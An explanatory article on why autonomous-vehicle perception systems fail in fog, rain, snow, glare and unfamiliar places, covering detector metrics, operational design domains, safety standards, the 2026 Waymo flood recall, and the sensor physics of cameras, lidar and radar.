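# Why vision systems fail in the field: weather, radar interference and unfamiliar conditions

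## What a perception system does and what it means for one to be brittle

Machine perception is the part of a robot, vehicle or monitoring system that turns raw sensor signals into a description of the surroundings. In a self-driving car, the description is usually a list of objects, such as a car 23 metres ahead, a pedestrian at the kerb and a traffic cone in the left lane, each with a position, a size and a confidence score. Other software, called the planner, uses the list to decide when to brake or steer. To turn signals into this list, engineers now mainly use neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. A network trained for this job is a perception model, and one that lists objects is a detector. Detectors score well on the datasets researchers publish for training and testing. They can do far worse in fog, at night, in another country or in front of something that no training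 example contained, often without any sign of it in their output.

### From one frame to a list of objects

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical set of sensors. Two small electric cars recorded the dataset in Boston and Singapore, each carrying six cameras, one lidar and five radars. A camera records colour and brightness but does not measure distance directly. These cameras took twelve images a second, each 1600 by 900 pixels. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The unit on these cars turned twenty times a second and produced up to 1.4 million points a second, each accurate to about 2 centimetres, at ranges up to 70 metres. The radars were FMCW (frequency-modulated continuous wave), the usual automotive type. An FMCW radar sends a chirp, which is a tone of rising frequency, and calculates distance from the frequency difference between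 the chirp and its echo. Radar also measures how fast an object approaches or recedes, and these units reached 250 metres, but radar returns fewer points than lidar and locates them less precisely.

A frame is what the sensors record at one moment. On the nuScenes cars, each camera fires as the lidar sweeps past the centre of its view, so that the picture and the lidar points match. Software then corrects for the car's own movement, and the frame goes to the detector. PointPillars, one of the detectors that Caesar and colleagues tested, uses only lidar. It gathers the last ten sweeps (half a second of driving), divides the space around the car into vertical columns, and computes numbers that describe the points in each column. Further network layers use these numbers to propose boxes. Each box has a centre, a length, width and height, a heading, a velocity, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian",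 and a confidence between 0 and 1. A last step deletes duplicates and any box with a confidence below a chosen threshold, leaving the final list of boxes. Camera detectors produce the same kind of list from images. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the scene.

### What the scores measure

To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes that people have drawn, using a rule for what counts as a match. In KITTI, an older driving dataset from Karlsruhe, the volume shared by the two boxes must be at least 70% of the volume they cover together for cars. The nuScenes rule uses only the distance between the two centres on the ground.

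Suppose a short clip contains five pedestrians and a detector returns six detections, sorted here by confidence. (The figures are invented.)

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.90 | yes | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.80 | no | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.70 | yes | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
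| 0.60 | no | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 0.40 | yes | 4 of 6 (67%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

Precision is the share of detections that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. With a threshold of 0.65, the planner receives the first four rows, which include one false alarm and miss two pedestrians. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 recovers one of them but adds a second false alarm. Average precision summarises all thresholds in one score. The simplest version averages one value per pedestrian, which is the precision at the row where that pedestrian first appears (100, 100, 75 and 67) or zero for the one who never appears. Here the score is 68 out of 100. Benchmarks vary the details and then average over classes. A car on the road runs at one threshold, so the score partly describes settings that the car will never use.

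An average over classes can also hide large differences between detectors. Caesar and colleagues found nearly equal average precision for PointPillars, a lidar detector (30.5), and MonoDIS, a camera detector (30.4). PointPillars scored much higher on cars, 68.4 to 47.8, but much lower on bicycles, 1.1 to 24.5. The bicycle gap arose partly because a thin frame reflects few laser pulses and partly because MonoDIS's training gave extra weight to rare classes.

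*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors that move between datasets, defines a detector as calibrated when predictions with a confidence score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. The six detections above have a mean confidence of 0.73, and four of them (67%) are right, so the detector appears slightly overconfident, though six are too few to be sure. With thousands of detections, researchers calculate the calibration error by sorting them into confidence bands, finding the gap in each band between mean confidence and the share that is right, and averaging the gaps, with more weight given to fuller bands. This measure excludes missed objects, such as the fifth pedestrian, because they have no confidence score. A detector that missed four pedestrians out of five could therefore still be perfectly calibrated.

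### Why a test score holds only for data drawn the same way

Training adjusts a network's internal numbers until the boxes it draws match those in a training set. A large network can fit its training examples closely without learning anything that carries over to new ones, so researchers score it on a separate test set. KITTI, for instance, has 7,481 training images and 7,518 test images.

The average error on held-out test frames estimates the average error in use if both sets of frames come from the same source in the same way. The estimate becomes more precise as the test set grows. It isn't reliable for frames from a different source, and adding more test frames from the original source doesn't fix that. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes this as a weakness of the whole field, because traditional machine learning has assumed one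 fixed distribution of inputs and its algorithms break down when the distribution changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications".

How a driving dataset is made therefore affects what its scores mean. Crews normally start with clean lenses and working sensors whose readings agree. KITTI contains only daytime scenes in clear weather. For nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues chose 84 drives, totalling 15 hours at an average of 16 km/h, and picked out by hand 1,000 "interesting" scenes of 20 seconds each. They favoured busy junctions, construction sites, jaywalkers and rare objects such as ambulances and animals, but only 19.4% of the frames show rain and 11.6% show night. Labelling narrowed the data further, because the annotators boxed an object only if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it. A pedestrian whom neither sensor picked up is therefore missing from the labels, and a detector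 loses no marks for failing to find him. The detection score counts ten of the 23 labelled classes. *Benchmarking 3D Perception Robustness to Common Corruptions and Sensor Failure* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the data in many large 3D datasets as "meticulously cleaned" and concludes that such data cannot show how reliable a model will be in deployment.

### Fog, a new city, a flooded road

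A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. Statisticians sort shifts by what changes mathematically. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) separates covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right answer for a given input does not, from semantic shift, where classes appear that were not in the training data. Sorting shifts by cause is more practical for planning tests, because running a fog machine, travelling abroad and finding unusual objects are different tasks.

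Fog degrades the data a perception system receives without changing the scene itself. Engineers call this kind of change a corruption; other examples are noise, blur and lost lidar points. In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) added simulated fog, snow and darkness to nuScenes images and ran 30 camera-based models on them. Two of the detectors scored almost the same on the original images, but the one with the slightly higher score was much less robust to fog and darkness. A version of PolarFormer scored 0.460 on the original images and a version of BEVerse scored 0.467, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines average precision with accuracy of position, size, heading and speed. PolarFormer kept 93% of its score in simulated fog and 56% in simulated darkness, while BEVerse kept 60% and 13%.

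**A changed scene or population.** Here every sensor may work perfectly. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, trained a lidar detector on KITTI, where it reached an average precision of 82.5 for nearby, unobstructed cars. On data that the company Waymo had recorded in Phoenix, San Francisco and Mountain View, the same detector scored 11.9, while one trained on Waymo's data scored 85.3. The Waymo recordings also used different lidars and included rain and night, so the drop had several possible causes. The main one was the size of the cars. Lidar points cover only the side of a car that faces the sensor, and the network has to infer the rest from the cars in its training data, which in Karlsruhe were smaller. When Wang and colleagues replaced the predicted sizes with the true ones and left everything else alone, the score rose from 11.9 to 77.1. (Strictly,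 this is more than covariate shift, since the same handful of points now calls for a longer box.)

*Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) reports sharp falls in performance between image datasets even when it scores only the classes that both contain, so differences in what each dataset labels do not fully explain such drops. Conditions can also shift without a change of city. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) compared successive weeks of one road-testing programme and found more U-turns on the routes, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary roadworks that slowed the test car.

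**Something absent from training.** None of the ten scored classes in nuScenes is standing water. A detector that can report only those classes cannot report a flooded road, even with better weather or a better camera. At most, it can return a box of the wrong class. Real cases are seldom so clear-cut. In the incident behind NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator, a driverless Waymo car detected the flood water, slowed and drove on.

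### Brittleness

A brittle system is usually defined as one that functions well within some bounds and poorly outside them, as Lohn (2020) explains in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*. He doubts that deep neural networks reliably do either, which makes the bounds hard to draw. A perception model can also be called brittle if it performs much worse after a change that a person would find small or could cope with. Fog so thick that a driver sees nothing will also blind a camera, but that is a limit of the sensor rather than brittleness. On the darkened images of Xie and colleagues, PolarFormer kept more than half its score, so much of the information was still in the pixels and BEVerse failed to use it.

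How far accuracy has to drop before a system counts as brittle depends on the task. The fall from 82.5 to 11.9 may partly reflect poorly fitted boxes rather than missed cars. Wang and colleagues also tested detectors trained elsewhere on KITTI, and found that they located about as many cars as the KITTI-trained detector once the required overlap was relaxed below 40%. A box of the wrong length may do little harm when the task is keeping a gap to the car in front but could do a lot when overtaking, and an average-precision score doesn't reflect that difference.

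A drop in performance is much easier to manage when the system warns of it. Given a warning, the planner can slow down, rely on another sensor, stop, or hand over to a driver with time to react. Without one, it continues at full speed, because it receives the same empty list of detected objects whether the road is clear or the camera cannot see. Confidence scores should provide this warning, but distribution shift makes them less reliable too. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) measured the calibration error of a classifier trained on two collections of digit images. The error was 1.54 percentage points on familiar data and 16.2 on a third collection.

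Correcting the confidence scores solves only part of the problem. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares two earlier experiments. In one, a detector used on a new driving dataset erred mostly by missing objects, which leave no score to correct. In the other, recalibration brought confidence closer to actual accuracy on foggy street scenes, but the fog still made the box positions less accurate. Some vehicles therefore have a separate function, called degradation detection, that checks during driving whether perception has become unreliable. This function can also fail. In the crashes reviewed in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla's driver-assistance system either did not detect the impaired visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact.

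A held-out test covers little of this. *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists performance on familiar data as one measure of reliability, alongside performance on slightly changed data and the ability to recognise very different data. Judging a system before deployment requires evidence on all of these, and the order of the work matters. The first step is to define the operating conditions, meaning the places, weather, light and traffic in which the system is meant to work. The next is to identify how those conditions, including signals from other radars, affect each sensor and the trained model. Those effects determine what to test, first with simulated corruptions and then in real bad weather and unfamiliar places. Engineers use the results to estimate how often the system will fail. If the estimate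 is too high, they can change the sensors or the training data, and they need degradation detection for the failures that remain. The National Academies describe a similar sequence in ordinary safety engineering, in which engineers identify hazards, assess their likelihood and consequences, and then add safeguards. In practice engineers have to repeat the sequence, because the old test scores no longer describe a model once it has a new sensor or new training data.

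## Setting out the conditions the system will meet

A usable definition of the operating conditions states each one as something people can measure, with a limit. "Cities, in most weather" is too vague, because two engineers could disagree about whether a particular street on a particular evening qualifies.

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls the full set of conditions a system is designed for its operational design domain. The domain can restrict place, weather and time of day, and can require that certain road or traffic features be present or absent. It belongs to one function of one vehicle, so a car may have a wide domain for keeping its lane and a narrow one for driving itself. A driverless taxi is at level 4 of the standard, which means that it has to bring itself to a safe state when it leaves its domain, without relying on anyone inside to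 take over. (Noticing the exit is a separate problem, and a hard one.)

### Limits and measurements

ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, supplies a common vocabulary for these descriptions. It divides a domain into scenery, such as road types and junctions; environmental conditions, such as weather and light; and dynamic elements, meaning traffic and the vehicle's own motion. Part of the description for an invented taxi service might look like this:

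| Factor | Limit | Where the measurement comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | at least 200 m | roadside or airport instruments |
| Rain | at most 10 mm/h over any ten minutes | rain gauges, weather radar |
| Light | at least 1 lux at the road surface | light meter |
| Low sun | at least 10° above the horizon when ahead | time, position and heading |
| Road | paved, limit up to 40 mph, no roadworks | map, city permits |
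| Standing water | at most 10 cm deep | gauges at known flood points |
| Nearby transmitters | at most 20 other radars at 76–81 GHz within 100 m | radio survey of the route |

How a condition is measured matters as much as the number. A rain gauge that collects 10 mm in an hour may have recorded steady rain, or ten minutes at 60 mm/h and then nothing. Lux measures the light that falls on a surface, and works well for telling a lit street (around 10 lux) from an unlit one. It doesn't help with glare, because a low sun that blinds a camera gives a high reading, so the table needs a separate row for the sun's angle.

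The limits also depend on each other. A car travelling at speed *v* needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*a* to stop, where *t* is its reaction time and *a* is its braking rate. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 4 m/s², which is reasonable on a wet road, it needs about 27 metres from 25 mph and 58 metres from 40 mph. Its detector must therefore find a stopped car or a pedestrian at more than twice the distance on the faster road, so a visibility limit that is adequate at 25 mph may be too lax at 40 mph.

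Finally, the description needs a rule for conditions that nobody listed. A rule that lets the service operate only in listed conditions puts an unlisted hazard such as volcanic ash outside the domain, while a rule that allows any condition the list doesn't forbid puts it inside. The stricter rule is safer in principle, but it works only if the car or the control room can detect the unlisted condition.

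### Triggering conditions

A car can stay within every limit in the table and still do something dangerous. ISO 21448 (2022) deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It applies, for example, to a lidar that works exactly as built but in conditions its designers did not provide for. A lidar with a failed circuit falls under ISO 26262 instead. ISO 21448 attributes the hazards it covers to a functional insufficiency, which can be a gap in the specification (it doesn't define what the system should do) or a limit on performance (the system cannot do what the specification requires).

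A triggering condition is the feature of a scenario that turns an insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. Suppose a car turns west in the evening and the sun is directly behind a pedestrian on a crossing. The low sun is the triggering condition, and the insufficiency is that the camera cannot record very bright and very dark areas in the same picture. The detector misses the pedestrian, so the planner does not brake. The same sun and camera would have caused no harm if the crossing had been empty. Engineers can start from a known weakness of a sensor or model and ask what would expose it, or start from a condition in the operational design domain and ask how it affects each component.

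ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For a known hazardous scenario, engineers can change the system, narrow its domain, or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to deal with because engineers must first search for them, using road driving, randomised simulation and reports from vehicles already in use. Each scenario they find moves into the known group. The standard requires evidence that the remaining risk in both groups is low enough, but it does not require the unknown group to be empty.

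### Why the list cannot be complete

A test plan might cover ten factors: visibility, rain, snowfall, light, the sun's angle, road type, speed, traffic density, the number of nearby radars and the type of object to detect. With five levels for each factor, there would be 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one minute per test, trying them all would take more than 18 years without a break, and the developers would have to start again after changing the model.

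Software testers often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every level of every factor occurs at least once together with every level of every other factor. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, so the tests have to include 1,125 combinations of two. Since a single test includes 45 of them, the total can be very small. In fact 45 tests are enough:

1. Number the levels of each factor from 0 to 4. Let the first two factors, *a* and *b*, run through all 25 of their combinations.
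2. Set the next four factors to *a*+*b*, *a*+2*b*, *a*+3*b* and *a*+4*b*, subtracting 5 as often as needed to get back to a number from 0 to 4. Any two of the six values now determine *a* and *b*, so 25 tests cover every pair among the first six factors.
3. Let factors 7 to 10 copy factors 1 to 4. The only combinations still missing are those in which a factor and its own copy have different levels. There are 20 of these for each copied factor, and 20 more tests can run through them for all four at once.

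Reducing 9.8 million tests to 45 leaves at least 64% of the combinations of any three factors untested, because three factors have 125 combinations of levels and 45 tests can include at most 45 of them. A detector might find a pedestrian in fog by day, in clear air at night, and in fog at night if he wears a bright coat, but miss him in fog at night in a dark one. A pairwise set could easily skip that case. Testers accept this risk for ordinary software because many bugs need only one or two particular settings to appear, but there is no guarantee that the same is true of a trained model. A model's failures are also often intermittent, and a combination that fails one time in twenty will usually pass a single test.

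Testing more combinations of the same ten factors would still leave other gaps. The tests skip values between the chosen levels and ignore the order of events. For example, an underpass can stay flooded after rainfall has dropped to 0 mm/h. The tests also miss any factor that isn't on the list, such as standing water.

### The Waymo flood recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and, according to the recall report Waymo filed with NHTSA, "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept the car into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater in the same city earlier that month.

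Waymo restricted its service the same day, and on 24 April its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, all with the company's fifth- or sixth-generation driving system. Waymo said all of them had the defect. A software recall like this does not require cars to go back to a workshop. Waymo owns all the vehicles and had already applied an interim remedy to them on 20 April.

The report describes the defect as a car that "may slow but not stop" on faster roads after detecting a flooded lane that may be impassable. The system detected the water and recognised that it might be too deep, so the sensors were not blinded, but it responded in the wrong way. In ISO 21448 terms, deep water across a fast road was the triggering condition, and the insufficiency lay somewhere between detecting the water and deciding what to do. Waymo left the report's field for the cause blank. The specification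 may not have required a stop at that speed, or the software may have misjudged the depth.

The trade publication GovTech reported that floodwater in Phoenix had trapped Waymos with passengers aboard, including during a storm the previous September. Flooding was therefore a hazardous scenario known to the company before San Antonio, even if the developers had not foreseen this particular combination of water, road and response.

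The interim remedy narrowed the operational design domain but did not change how the car responds to water. Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded high-speed road. This can work only if someone predicts the flood. NHTSA's acknowledgement of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), noted that Waymo had not supplied a remedy and required an amended report.

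Nine days later, heavy rain and blocked storm drains flooded parts of Atlanta, and an empty Waymo got stuck. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reported, from the company's own account, that this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before Waymo's internal triggers had taken effect, so the weather limits came too late. Rain in mm/h is a poor guide to the depth of water on the road anyway, since depth also depends on slopes, drains and the previous hours of rain. Weather limits would not help at all with a flood from a burst water main. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reported that Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to one.

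One of the newspaper's videographers, Rachael Knudsen, was riding in another Waymo that afternoon and got stuck three times. The car first pulled into a flooded church car park, and a remote agent had to reverse it out. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and later, under a bridge, it took the deeper of two lanes. This is only one passenger's account, but the second incident seems different from what happened in San Antonio. Perception may have been at fault in Atlanta, because a car that does not slow down has either failed to detect the water or estimated that it was shallow.

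Waymo said only one car in Atlanta needed recovery, but Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reported that six cities were without service after that week's storms.

A rule to stop at all water would also cause problems. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* cites witnesses who said that in early May a Waymo in Austin blocked a lane in front of water that human drivers next to it were crossing easily. The car has to estimate depth well enough to tell a puddle from a flood while it still has room to stop.

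Waymo has since changed the software. When it reopened to passengers in San Antonio in September, it said that its cars could detect floodwater and adjust their routes better, and that its weather alerts reacted faster (CultureMap San Antonio, *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxi after April flooding incident*, 2026). It is unclear whether this update is the permanent remedy the regulator had asked Waymo to describe. For a later recall over motorway construction zones, Waymo did describe a permanent remedy in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, which lists software that recognises the zones better and slows the car when it may be in one.

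Flooding disrupted Waymo's cars again on 18 November 2026, when the company suspended its Bay Area service during heavy rain. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that several cars had caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets. An incident register, The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, lists one car that blocked traffic at a flooded junction and another that was disabled on Bayshore Boulevard. Waymo had tracked the storm in advance and had already reduced its fleet. Some of the San Francisco cars may have stopped at the edge of deep water, which holds up traffic but is much better than entering a creek. The disabled car is harder to explain this way.

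### Extending the limits to snow

Waymo narrowed its operating conditions because of floods, but it is trying to widen them to include snow. Its *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes four steps. The first is to divide "snow" into separate conditions: light dustings, whiteouts, icy patches and snow piled along the roadside. To do this, Waymo collected tens of thousands of miles of data in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. The second step is to design the system, which Waymo says has heated, self-cleaning sensors and a model that distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road so that the car can adjust its speed and braking. Third, Waymo tests the system on public roads, on closed courses where the car loses grip on ice, and in simulation. Finally, it opens the service with "clear guidelines" on when its cars may operate, based on local conditions.

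On paper this covers detection and also the car's response, which is where the San Antonio car went wrong. But the account is Waymo's own, and it omits the figures an outsider would need to assess it, such as the snowfall rate, visibility or depth of snow at which service stops. The tens of thousands of miles driven in snow are also few compared with the 100 million driverless miles cited in the same post, at most about one for every thousand.

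There is little outside evidence. Hunt (2026), writing for the news site PhillyVoice, described footage Waymo released in March of its cars driving in six wintry places. The Philadelphia clip shows a lightly dusted street that ploughs had just cleared, though conditions in New York, Denver and Detroit looked harder. Waymo had begun autonomous tests in Philadelphia only in December, with a driver on board, and had not yet gone driverless there. Footage selected by a company can show that its cars are able to drive in snow, but not how often they fail, and Hunt doesn't report how often the drivers had to intervene. In November 2026, *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026), from the Detroit radio station WJR, still presented the local winter as a test that Waymo and its rival Tesla had yet to pass.

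## What fog, rain, snow and glare do to cameras, lidar and radar

Weather affects light and radio waves before they reach the sensor, and no model can use information the sensor never received. To choose a visibility limit, engineers have to work out how much of the signal still gets through from an object at the vehicle's stopping distance, such as a pedestrian 58 metres away when the vehicle is travelling at 40 mph on a wet road. A short formula gives a fair estimate for fog. The effects of rain and snow are harder to calculate, mainly because they also wet or cover the sensors.

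### Cameras in fog

Fog droplets scatter light from an object out of its path to the camera, so the object dims. They also scatter daylight from elsewhere into the camera, which lays a grey veil over the picture. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, a synthetic driving dataset, use the standard model of both effects to add fog to each pixel:

*I* = *J* · *t* + *A* · (1 − *t*), where *t* = exp(−*βd*)

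Here *J* is the brightness the pixel would have in clear air, *A* is the brightness of the fog and *I* is the brightness the camera records. The transmission *t* is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It falls exponentially with the distance *d*, at a rate set by the extinction coefficient *β*, which is higher in denser fog. If a dark coat and a pale wall are at the same distance, the fog adds the same amount of light to both, so the difference in brightness between them shrinks from *J*₁ − *J*₂ to (*J*₁ − *J*₂) · *t*.

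Weather stations report visibility as the meteorological optical range, the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its original strength. Setting exp(−*βV*) to 0.05 gives *V* = ln(20)/*β*, so *β* is about 3 divided by the visibility. At a visibility of 50 metres, *β* is 0.06 per metre, and an object 40 metres away keeps exp(−2.4), or about 9%, of its contrast. At a visibility of 200 metres, the invented taxi service's limit, the pedestrian at 58 metres keeps 42% of his contrast, compared with 3% at a visibility of 50 metres.

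Software can try to remove the fog by solving the equation for *J*, but it has to estimate *A* and *t*, and it cannot restore lost detail. In an ordinary image with 256 brightness levels, two surfaces that are 22 levels apart in clear air are only 2 apart when *t* is 0.09. Dividing by 0.09 restores the difference but multiplies the noise by about 11. The model also assumes even daylight, but at night much of the veil comes from the car's own headlights and is brightest close to the car.

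### Glare, darkness and dirty lenses

A camera pixel measures light by counting photons, up to a maximum. Beyond that it is saturated and records the same value however much brighter the scene gets. A low sun saturates the part of the image around it. It also causes lens flare, because some of its light bounces between the glass surfaces of the lens and lands on other parts of the image, where it lowers contrast much as fog does.

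Exposure control can recover only some of this. Cutting the exposure to an eighth brings a sky that was eight times too bright back into range, but the camera then collects only an eighth as many photons from a pedestrian in shadow. Software can brighten the dark areas afterwards, but it also amplifies their noise, and it cannot recover detail lost in saturated areas. Some cameras combine a short and a long exposure to cover a wider range of brightness, but anything that moves between the two can blur or appear twice. Automatic exposure can also be wrong. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a camera began to overexpose the white parts of a test target as the light changed after a foggy sunrise.

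Darkness causes a different problem, called photon noise. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that receives *N* of them on average typically varies by √*N* from one picture to the next. That is 1% for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100. A coat 10% darker than the wall behind it is therefore obvious at 10,000 photons per pixel, but at 100 the difference is no larger than the noise in a single pixel, although averaging over many pixels can still reveal it. A lit street at night might get a thousandth of the light of an overcast day, which makes the noise about 30 times larger relative to the signal. Amplifying the signal brightens the picture but increases the noise by the same factor. A longer exposure collects more photons but adds motion blur. If a car turns at 20° a second, an exposure of a fiftieth of a second smears the scene over 0.4°, or eight pixels for a camera with 20 pixels per degree.

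Drops and dirt on the lens blur one part of the picture. A raindrop bends light like a small, badly focused lens, and mud blocks it. A drop 5 mm wide on a window 5 cm in front of the lens covers roughly 6° of the view. At 40 metres, that is a patch 4 metres across, wide enough to contain a car.

Between January 2022 and March 2024, Smith and colleagues from Britain's National Physical Laboratory and the Met Office ran cameras, lidars and radars day and night at an outdoor site in Cardington, England, pointed at fixed targets up to 250 metres away. One day in October 2022 brought a downpour of more than 100 mm/h and, later, several hours of light rain below 7 mm/h. The researchers measured how sharply a camera reproduced the edge of a high-contrast target. During the downpour, sharpness fell as the rain got heavier. In the light rain, it varied widely and at times fell below the values from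 the downpour, because drops had formed on the window of the camera's housing. The comparison is imperfect because the heaviest rain fell before sunrise, when darkness also limited what the camera could see. Even so, a rule that allows driving in up to 10 mm/h of rain would have permitted it throughout the light rain, when the camera's view was at times worst.

Water can also collect without rain. For *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) drove about 700 km around Beijing in winter. They found that on snowy days, the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures produced a mist that blurred the camera's images.

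### Lidar in fog, rain and snow

Lidar provides its own light, so darkness doesn't affect it, but the light has to cross the fog twice. The fraction that reaches an object at distance *d* is exp(−*βd*), where *β* is the fog's extinction coefficient. The same fraction of the reflected light gets back to the sensor, which leaves exp(−2*βd*). Fog droplets are mostly larger than the wavelengths of both visible light and lidar lasers, so *β* is roughly the same for both. For an object 40 metres away at a visibility of 50 metres, the sensor receives about 0.8% of the light it would receive in clear air.

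Whether 0.8% is enough depends on how strong the return would be in clear air. The lidar that Smith and colleagues used has a clear-air range of 220 metres for a target that reflects 10% of the laser light, such as a dark car. Reflected light from a large target weakens with the square of the distance, so the same target returns about 30 times as much light at 40 metres as at 220. The fog cuts this by a factor of 120, leaving about a quarter of the strength the lidar needs. Its range for that target falls to about 32 metres. A surface that reflects more than 40% of the light could still register at 40 metres, so the lidar might detect a white van but miss a black car next to it.

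Researchers disagree about which sensor fog affects most. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025), a survey, lists lidar as the most affected, while Panwar and colleagues list cameras. Lidar loses a larger share of its signal, but a bright target may still return enough light to be usable when a camera has almost no contrast left, which may explain the disagreement.

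The calculation above is optimistic because it ignores light that the fog reflects. Every droplet sends a little of the pulse back towards the sensor, and the droplets nearest the sensor return the most. A lidar normally detects peaks in the returning light and reports a distance for only the strongest one, two or three. If the fog's peak is stronger than the car's, a lidar that reports one peak places a false point in empty air and discards the car.

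Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, measured how often lidar can still pick out a vehicle through fog. They placed one to three vehicles 10 to 20 metres from an experimental lidar in a car park and filled the gap with machine-made fog. The lidar recorded the full returning signal, including the parts an ordinary lidar would discard. They sorted 7,527 frames by how strongly the vehicles reflected compared with clear air. The vehicle was among the three strongest peaks for 87.1% of the laser directions aimed at it when the reflection kept at least 70% of its strength, 65.8% when it kept between 40% and 70%, and 34.9% when it kept less than 40%. In that last group, the vehicle produced the strongest peak for only 11.6% of directions. In uniform fog, the reflection from a car 15 metres away would drop to 40% at a visibility of about 100 metres, so the fog need not have been extreme.

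A detector might still have found the cars. This lidar's measurement directions are so closely spaced that a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall would fill nearly 8,000 of them at a distance of 15 metres. Keeping 11.6% of them would leave about 900 points. A car farther away, or a sensor with wider spacing, would leave far fewer. Ikeda and colleagues have not yet published detection results, and they note that their data contain only artificial fog and nearby vehicles.

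Real fog can be denser than this. In *Reading the Fog*, Lee (2026) drove a car with two roof-mounted lidars through heavy fog on a closed track and used the fog's reflections to calculate its density. The logarithm of the reflections' strength falls linearly with distance, with a slope of −2*β*, where *β* is the fog's extinction coefficient. Two recordings gave a *β* of 0.21 to 0.22 per metre. Lee divides 3.912 by *β* to get a usable range of 17 to 19 metres. That constant corresponds to a contrast of 2%, although the paper gives it as 5%. At 5%, the contrast used to define meteorological visibility, the distance would be about 14 metres. Either distance is too short for a car to stop from 25 mph on a wet road.

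Lidars differ in the visibility at which fog starts to produce false points. *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors* reports outdoor tests of three models. One began to produce false points when visibility fell below 2,500 metres, which most people would call haze. Another began at 800 metres, and the third produced almost none at any visibility. A visibility limit based on tests of one model may therefore be wrong for another.

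Rain weakens lidar returns less predictably. During the downpour at Cardington, a lidar target reflected less light, as expected, but the number of points on it rose. Smith and colleagues suspect that the wet surface scattered more light. An engineer judging the sensor by its point count would have concluded that it was working better than usual. Artificial rain can also mislead. Smith and colleagues cite an earlier test in which the lidar recorded the sprinklers' jets as vertical pillars. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) describes an attempt to avoid such problems by using sprinklers on an outdoor track and instruments to compare the drop sizes with those of real rain.

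A single snowflake is large enough to return a lidar point, so snowfall surrounds the car with scattered false points. Flakes also block the view of objects behind them and weaken the light that gets past. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026), which describes both effects, cautions that a reported drop of up to 50% in vehicle detections in heavy snow may be partly due to the sensors, because the figure came from pooling four datasets recorded with different lidars. Simulations are also limited, since they mostly add flakes to the air and leave out the snow that settles on cars and roads and changes their shape.

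### Radar in bad weather

An automotive radar at 77 GHz has a wavelength of about 4 mm, at least a hundred times the size of a typical fog droplet. Droplets that small scatter almost none of the signal, and the little they absorb is proportional to the mass of water in the air. *Terahertz for Radar applications and Wireless Communication* (2025) gives a water content of about 0.5 grams per cubic metre when visibility is 50 metres. The usual formula for small droplets then gives a loss of less than 2 decibels per kilometre. A loss of 10 decibels leaves a tenth of the power, and 20 leaves a hundredth. A laser in the same fog, with a *β* of 0.06, loses 260 decibels per kilometre.

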